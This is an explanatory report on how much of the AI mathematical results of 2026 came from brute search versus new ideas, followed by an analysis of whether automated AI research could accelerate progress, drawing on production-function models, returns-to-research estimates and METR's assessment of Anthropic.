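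Other researchers' ratings agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and none of the other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, but most models did not improve consistently with more reasoning. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to.

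These accuracy rates limit what search can achieve without a verifier. Choosing between two proposals at random finds the better one half the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time therefore achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement over chance, and one who is right 77% of the time achieves just over half. An agent could write thousands of proposals overnight, but with a judge this weak, most of the benefit of having so many would be lost.

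Experts are not reliable judges either, since their ratings agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. The 77% figure applies to the clearest cases, and Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts, not whether the preferred projects would have succeeded. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest, a more objective measure. The models did badly at this too, but its researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

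## AI proofs of 2026: how much was search

Unlike research plans, mathematical proofs can be checked automatically. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step, and people need only confirm that the checked statement is the theorem they meant. A laboratory can therefore let AI systems write as many candidate proofs as it can pay for. On 20 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several results without a certificate had.

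A proof checker does not make the search for a proof short. For a whole theorem, it only accepts or rejects each attempt. Lean also checks each lemma, or intermediate result, separately, which can confirm partial progress, but only once somebody has found lemmas that lead to the theorem. Lean does not show whether a correct lemma is useful.

The AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 were language models trained on a large mathematical literature. They did not enumerate strings of symbols, which would have been hopeless. Their success could still have come from a huge number of attempts, from new ideas, or from persisting with known methods that people had abandoned too early.

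### Known methods and patience

The unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among n dots on a page can be exactly one inch apart. In a large square grid with one-inch spacing, most dots have four others at that distance, which gives nearly 2n pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of an inch instead, most dots have 12 others exactly an inch away, which gives nearly 6n pairs. Four of the 12 are five steps along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that a carefully chosen spacing improves slightly on a simple grid, and conjectured that no arrangement could do better.

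In May 2026 OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be an inch apart. Its researchers asked an internal language model whether Erdős was right, and the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and a counterexample, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model built a grid with special symmetries in a higher-dimensional space, then mapped it onto the flat surface so that more pairs were an inch apart. Outside mathematicians saw only an edited version of the reasoning, so they could not judge how much trial and error it took.

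Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University thinks the experts who studied the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent that time looking for one. Most people had mistakenly believed Erdős and tried to prove him right, which kept them from using familiar tools to find a counterexample. Wood also recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers, which the model had not credited. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, agreed that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new. Will Sawin, another of the mathematicians OpenAI consulted, soon improved on its construction.

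The cycle double cover conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are dots joined by lines called edges. It says that if no edge is the only link between two parts of a graph, one can choose loops so that every edge lies in exactly two of them. On a cube, for example, each of the 12 edges lies in the outlines of exactly two faces. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the conjecture in under an hour with 64 subagents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

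OpenAI published the prompt, which is mostly about effort and checking:

- The model had to assume that a complete proof existed. It could not search the internet to find out whether the problem was open, or answer that it was.
- Partial results, and proofs that relied on other unproved conjectures, did not count.
- Most subagents did not know which approach currently looked best.
- Other agents attacked each candidate proof, using a list of typical errors.
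- The model had to work for at least eight hours before it could consider giving up.

The third rule makes sense because the repeated-sampling formula assumes independent attempts. If all 64 agents followed the same lead, they would amount to little more than one attempt.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof short and elementary, and said somebody could have found it in the 1980s. He traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI's write-up did not cite. He suspects the key step needed a small, counterintuitive change to an obvious approach. A person would have tried the obvious version, seen it fail and moved on. The AI kept trying variations, in a search guided by the literature.

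Bloom expects AI to solve more problems that need "only existing, well-developed, theory, plus a lot of patience and belief", but thinks these are probably a small proportion of open problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that such problems survive because people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

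Also in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture concerned functions that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points can land in the same place. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet sends three points to the same place. A single calculation confirms this, which makes counterexamples good targets for search, but the calculation doesn't explain why the function exists. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the answer but would like to be able to "tell a story" (*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling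 change’*, 2026).

### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents and a human strategy

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down so that the speed at some point becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that it can.

The strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, called layers, into one that blows up. Each layer needs an outside force acting on the fluid. Each force is smooth, but their combination can be irregular, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. The remaining task was to find a sequence of layers that kept the combined force smooth.

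OpenAI assigned about 10,000 agents to the problem. They exchanged almost 5 million messages and found a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to formalize the proof in Lean. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. If every agent worked throughout, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Of these cases, this one comes closest to success through sheer volume, but people had already narrowed the problem to one missing step.

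The origin of the proof is disputed. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had used several AI models to solve related problems, including a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. He also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have accessed work the pair had done with OpenAI's models.

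Bubeck denied this, saying "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem in a completely different way, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the Euler problem first.

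Knowing which method works can replace an enormous amount of search, so the dispute affects how much credit the 10,000 agents deserve. Even by OpenAI's account, it began its attempt because of rumours that the pair had solved a Millennium problem. Such a rumour makes spending millions of dollars on the problem look much more worthwhile, although it reveals no mathematics.

### A new kind of code

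On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706. The results included a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

A unique game has many variables, each with several possible values. Every rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The unique games conjecture is that it is as hard as SAT to distinguish games where nearly all the rules can hold at once from games where almost none can. If the conjecture is true, many standard approximation methods in optimisation do as well as any fast algorithm can, unless SAT has a fast algorithm.

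The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, sent him her first impressions that night. Proofs in this field often use a code, a redundant way of writing a solution that lets a test catch fakes by reading only a few positions. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike either code specialists would have expected. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and still suspects a proof with a more natural code exists.

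Her verdict is provisional, because hardly anyone had understood the proof by then. But she knew what people had already tried, and her description is very different from Bloom's or Wood's. Patience with known methods doesn't explain why an expert in the problem would find the construction alien.

A matrix multiplication result in the same release also seems to do more than refine earlier work. AlphaEvolve's method for 4×4 matrices, applied recursively to n×n matrices, takes about n^2.79 steps, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. Theorists had already reached about n^2.37 by other means. OpenAI's October paper gives n^2.25, and Aaronson describes its approach as completely different from the previous record's.

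### An algorithm that shrinks a search

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted, would have limited how far any insight could shrink the search in 3-SAT, the form of SAT in which each clause has three alternatives. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero. A better algorithm might lower the constant in the exponent, but adding a fixed number of variables would still double the work.

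In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms that break the limit. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every c. The next table uses logarithms to base 2 and assumes that K is 1.

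| Variables | New exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 100% |
| 2^64 | 75% |
| 2^256 | 50% |
| 2^1,024 | 31% |
| 2^131,071 | 5% |

Both algorithms count a formula's solutions without listing them, which can take less computation. For example, if 100 variables fall into ten groups of ten, and no clause connects two groups, a program can count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the results. It tests 10,240 partial assignments instead of about 10^30 complete ones. Hard formulas don't split this way, but the algorithms save a growing share of the exponent on those too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) cites several papers on tensor rank, the mathematics behind AlphaEvolve's work on matrices, which suggests that the saving draws on the same field.

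The saving does not help any real solver, because the insight behind it takes effect only on inputs far too large for any computer to store. Stefan Szeider, who helped to run the Time Leap Challenge with old and new SAT solvers, found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. According to Computational Complexity, the method also gives nothing new for some related problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

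Finding the algorithm took surprisingly little search. Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found its core on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. AlphaCode generated a million samples for a single contest problem, or about 300 million tokens at 300 tokens per program. The newer model probably used far more compute per token, but it must have made far fewer attempts.

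Within days, two researchers posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). They say the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore possible constructions. The existence of an elementary proof suggests that specialists could have found the algorithm years ago. Perhaps, as with unit distances, too few of them had looked for something they believed impossible.

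### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x above 2 had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis says that the error in this estimate for primes up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

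On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, that also covers a more general version of the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof had 175,187 Lean files. Rubinstein ran four separate checks on it and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

In an account quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes a partnership with Claude. The timeline begins on 6 October with a technique OpenAI had just released, and ends on 16 November. The technique descends from one Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge saw that two ideas from a simplified problem might work together and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

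One of Claude's suggestions stood out to Alpöge, who expected it to astonish other mathematicians. It involved theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 if X is a million. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) places the difficulty in a single estimate, which these chains help to establish, and describes the remaining steps as well understood.

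The proof's length, 17.4 million lines, is weak evidence of brute force because it reveals little about the size of the idea or the number of attempts behind it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the lines. The rest builds tools, including established theories that were missing from Lean's library. Volunteers who tried to remove unused code could cut at most about 8%, so the files were not full of abandoned attempts. But within days of the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, also working with Claude, rewrote the proof in 76,000 lines, about 1/230 of the original length.

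It is still unclear how new the idea is. Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Williams wrote four days after the release that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but thirteen required statements still lacked a full proof in ordinary mathematical language.

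### Comparing effort with novelty

| Result | Known effort | What people supplied | How new the idea seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Hundreds of pages of reasoning | The question | Known tools in a new place |
| Cycle double cover | Under 64 agent-hours | A prompt demanding persistence | A small twist on a method from 1983 |
| Navier–Stokes | Up to 880,000 agent-hours | The overall strategy | The missing step in that strategy |
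| 3-SAT (Anthropic) | 14 million tokens | No input to the core algorithm | A method that a standard hypothesis ruled out |
| Riemann hypothesis | Six weeks of work with Claude | The initial combination of ideas | Not yet clear |

At an assumed 50 tokens a second, one agent would take about 78 hours to write 14 million tokens. By that measure, the 3-SAT algorithm took about as much work as the cycle double cover proof and one ten-thousandth as much as Navier–Stokes. The comparison is crude because the models and their speeds differed, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a large gap. The Navier–Stokes search, the largest known, completed a strategy that people had designed, while the far smaller 3-SAT search overturned a hypothesis that had stood since 1999.

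Brute force therefore explains these results poorly. Guided search explains the unit-distance and cycle double cover results well, while the 3-SAT and Unique Games results seem to have needed new ideas from the machine. But part of the models' skill also came from trial and error during training.

### Failures, costs and controls

Bloom points out that companies attack many open problems at once and announce only the ones they solve. OpenAI's 372 proofs would mean a success rate of 50% if its systems tried 744 problems, but only 1% if they tried 37,200. The lower rate would make the release look much more like a wide search for easy targets. Similarly, the 14 million tokens reported for a single problem may count only the successful run and leave out many failed ones.

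Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that earlier AI proofs may have been of famous problems that happened to suit AI, but that this objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it as a test long in advance. That reduces the selection problem for a single result, but it does not show how much computing the result took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed this.

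No laboratory has published a controlled comparison for any of these proofs. Useful tests would include giving an older model the same compute, replacing 10,000 communicating agents with 10,000 independent ones, and giving the original model the problem without the human strategy.

Two companies solving the same problem is the nearest thing to a repeated experiment. This happened with 3-SAT, and again on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ. Roughly, this means that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent, a formula that combines the numbers in a square table, in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the two proofs give different lower bounds on the number of steps. Such coincidences make it less likely that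 either company succeeded through one lucky run, although the Navier–Stokes episode shows that rumours can prompt a rival to work on the same problem.

Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than 900 pages long, without AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it is far from ready. If it holds up, mathematicians will be able to compare his route to the theorem with the one Alpöge and Claude took.

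## What the record implies for automated AI research

The mathematical proofs of 2026 had a checker that could reject a wrong attempt at little cost. AI companies want something similar for their own research, with AI systems that propose, run and judge the experiments behind the next model. One argument that this would speed up AI progress enormously has four steps:

1. Search can replace insight wherever candidates are cheap to produce and to check.
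2. AI research is such a field, because benchmarks can score any new model automatically.
3. Automated researchers can make far more attempts than people can.
4. AI progress will therefore accelerate.

### Objections to each step

The record only partly supports the claim that brute-force search can substitute for insight. Twenty years of faster hardware did not enable Knuth's plain DPLL solver to solve any more problems, and a thousand times as many samples raised AlphaCode's score by only 13 points. But automated researchers guide their search with the published literature, and Claude needed only 14 million tokens to find the core of its 3-SAT algorithm, so they may supply some of the insight themselves.

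How quickly an AI research idea can be checked depends on the size of the test. An idea in Karpathy's autoresearch takes five minutes to test. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and no company can repeat it for every idea. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models, which can mislead them. According to curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM and the Transformer would perform equally well at about 3 × 10^12 operations, and the LSTM would do better at any smaller scale. Real experiments are much larger than that. But a new method whose curve crossed the old one's at 10^24 operations would lose every small-scale test, and a search that kept only the winners would discard it.

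Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a method at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend. If they could predict the results of a full training run from runs a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many informative experiments with the same compute. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small models is already possible, but that such experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest runs as those runs keep growing.

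The number of attempts could rise. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost the same to run as today's systems, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. But the AI systems would still have to share the compute for experiments, and many would duplicate each other's work.

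Good judgement can make up for part of that shortage. Suppose one idea in 100 works, so that a laboratory testing ideas at random needs 100 experiments for each success. If a judge first rejects 80% of the bad ideas and only 20% of the good ones, the laboratory needs about 26 experiments per success, as if its compute had grown almost fourfold. The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems have such judgement. The best model in the TASTE study was barely better than chance at choosing between research proposals, but Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas would succeed.

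Even with many good attempts, slow steps could hold back the whole process. If AI made 90% of a research project instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the project would finish at most ten times faster. Better AI can ease this limit by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do and by getting more research out of each unit of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two effects separately.

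### How far extra researchers can replace compute

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one is

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, whether from people or AI systems, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

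The next table sets a to 0.5, holds K at 1 and raises L from a starting value of 1.

| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and 100 times the labour multiplies the pace of research by 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. Even infinitely many researchers could only double the pace, because they would be waiting for experiments. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and the same increase in labour multiplies the pace by (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

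Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They therefore regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices. In their model, the slope is the elasticity.

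Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute. As the largest models grow, each such experiment costs more. The two versions give opposite answers:

| Data | Elasticity, compute as the input | Elasticity, frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
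| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra frontier experiments.

Both answers are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the second regression controls for research compute when it controls for training compute, so its estimate of substitution depends only on changes in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu concede that this version "could be badly wrong". The first version is also less stable than they suggest. They describe all their checks as qualitatively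 similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of 1, with a margin of error that includes 1.

An elasticity of 1 is a common compromise. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes it for scientists and compute before testing other values.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Progress could jump with a million automated researchers, then slow again as ideas became harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, the acceleration can sustain itself only if each improvement brings the next one sooner.

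Whether it does depends on r, the returns to research effort. In the model behind r, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β) × I^λ, where I is research input. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ exceeds β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

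If λ is 1 and r is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 21% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8 instead, each takes 19% longer. With r at 1.5, the formula implies that infinitely many doublings would take less than five times as long as the first, so it must fail at some point. Davidson and Houlden therefore include software's distance from its physical limits alongside r in their paper on how fast and how large such an explosion could be.

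Chan and colleagues calculate that if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck, full automation would raise progress to ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. But in the best-documented case, Stockfish, r was 0.83.

An r above 1 is also enough only if researchers can easily replace compute. At an elasticity of 1, the fixed compute for experiments contributes no growth, and the condition becomes

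(1 − a) × r > 1

When labour and compute are equally important, self-sustaining acceleration requires r to exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and acceleration can sustain itself only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas become easier to find, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

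This correction can reverse the forecast. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the 2025 analysis behind the range of 1.2 to 1.9, also covers the case where compute supplies two thirds of the research input. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, this cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. The same correction would also bring the default r of 1.25 in *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, below 1. But GATE models an economy that keeps investing in chips, so its growth does not depend on software improving itself at fixed compute.

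### The dispute over compute

Epoch AI researchers have argued that compute would soon stop a software-driven explosion. They pointed to American manufacturing, where one study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. In the model above, an elasticity of 0.7 caps the pace of progress at five or six times today's.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to automated AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that a laboratory would progress six times faster if every employee were as good as its best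 employee than if every employee were as good as its median one.

Davidson adds that companies need only one way to improve AI that uses little compute, such as small experiments or better software around an existing model. He thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. He bases these estimates on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, not on measurements. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

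He answers the worry about frontier experiments with historical evidence. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This argument is weaker if the gains depended on scale, because larger training runs would then have increased the measured benefit of old ideas such as the Transformer, which could hide a slowdown in finding new ones.

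Forethought's later notes on scale-dependent algorithms estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if training runs had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations. This suggests that progress would be slow once compute stops growing. But Forethought also raises the possibility that each level of compute may reveal new ideas that were useless or hard to notice below it. Automated researchers working with today's much larger training runs might then find many unexplored ideas, and the rate at 10^18 operations would be a poor guide. Epoch AI also thinks earlier analyses erred in both directions, because they used estimates of software progress that were too low but ignored its dependence on scale.

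Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Stockfish estimate, is among the best-known sceptics of a rapid intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that such an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he is sceptical more about when a fast explosion is likely than about whether one is possible.

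### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks from August 2026 trying to measure how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied the company's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, compared with Anthropic's average between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

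The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

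The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Adding the most recent ones raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The interviews suggest one way AI could have contributed. Brinsa reports that a researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. AI here increases the number of attempts in the search, while people still choose many of the ideas. Another employee, however, thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

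Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no compute or data bottleneck holding back progress. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which could narrow the range for r and the elasticity. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic while the two organizations were in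 contact, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

To double the pace of progress, AI must more than double researchers' output, because their work is only one input. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers once spent half their time coding and nothing else has become faster, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times as much research per person. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5, partly because AI may write longer or less useful code. A second formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, converts a 2.8-fold gain for researchers into a 1.8-fold gain for research as a whole.

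In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much researchers must be sped up. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Part of the improvement in models comes from growth in training compute, so doubling the total pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers must be sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is about ten times, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

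Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Such self-reports deserve little weight, because in a trial METR ran in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster although it had actually slowed them down by about 20%.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra summarises as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. In August the company's public report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated that one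 of its main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

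Evidence from other companies is less useful. OpenAI told METR that practically every part of the company uses AI, and Google described using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, according to Chan and colleagues. Neither statement gives a rate of improvement. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 fails some of its research debugging tasks, which experienced staff can complete in hours or days. Across the field, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which may also explain part of the speed-up at Anthropic.

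### The past case AI research most resembles

Stockfish's development comes closest to the four-step argument, because test games quickly show whether each change improves the engine. Some AI research is similar, such as speeding up chip routines or correcting faults that a test can measure, and agents already do well at it. But the gains can be small, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

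Finding better ways to train large models is more like architecture search and past progress in language models. Testing an idea reliably requires a training run, and the largest gains came from a few ideas that became more valuable with scale. The 3-SAT result suggests a more favourable comparison. If AI systems can find ideas of that quality by reasoning alone, they can do without many experiments.

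The forecast changes a great deal with the comparison. The elasticities below are illustrations, since nobody has measured them for these cases.

| If AI research mostly consists of | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that only frontier-scale runs can test | 0.5 | 2-fold | Ideas get easier to find |
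| Ideas that small runs can partly test | 1 | 10-fold | r above 2 |
| Ideas that reasoning or quick tests can settle | 2 | 30-fold | r above 1 |

The middle row fits the record best. DeepMind was able to find the Chinchilla correction with small models, but it needed over 400 of them, and OpenAI still found that many promising ideas failed at larger scale. If that row is right, automation would greatly accelerate research, but most central estimates of r are too low for the acceleration to sustain itself without more chips. Companies are adding chips, though. Kwa estimates that compute is growing threefold a year, which alone would raise research input about 1.6-fold.

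METR's result cannot yet show which row is right. With ten times the labour, the model gives a pace 1.8 to 4.3 times the old one, depending on the elasticity, and METR's result is compatible with most of that range. The forecasts differ clearly only when labour has grown at least a hundredfold. To find out sooner, Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress.
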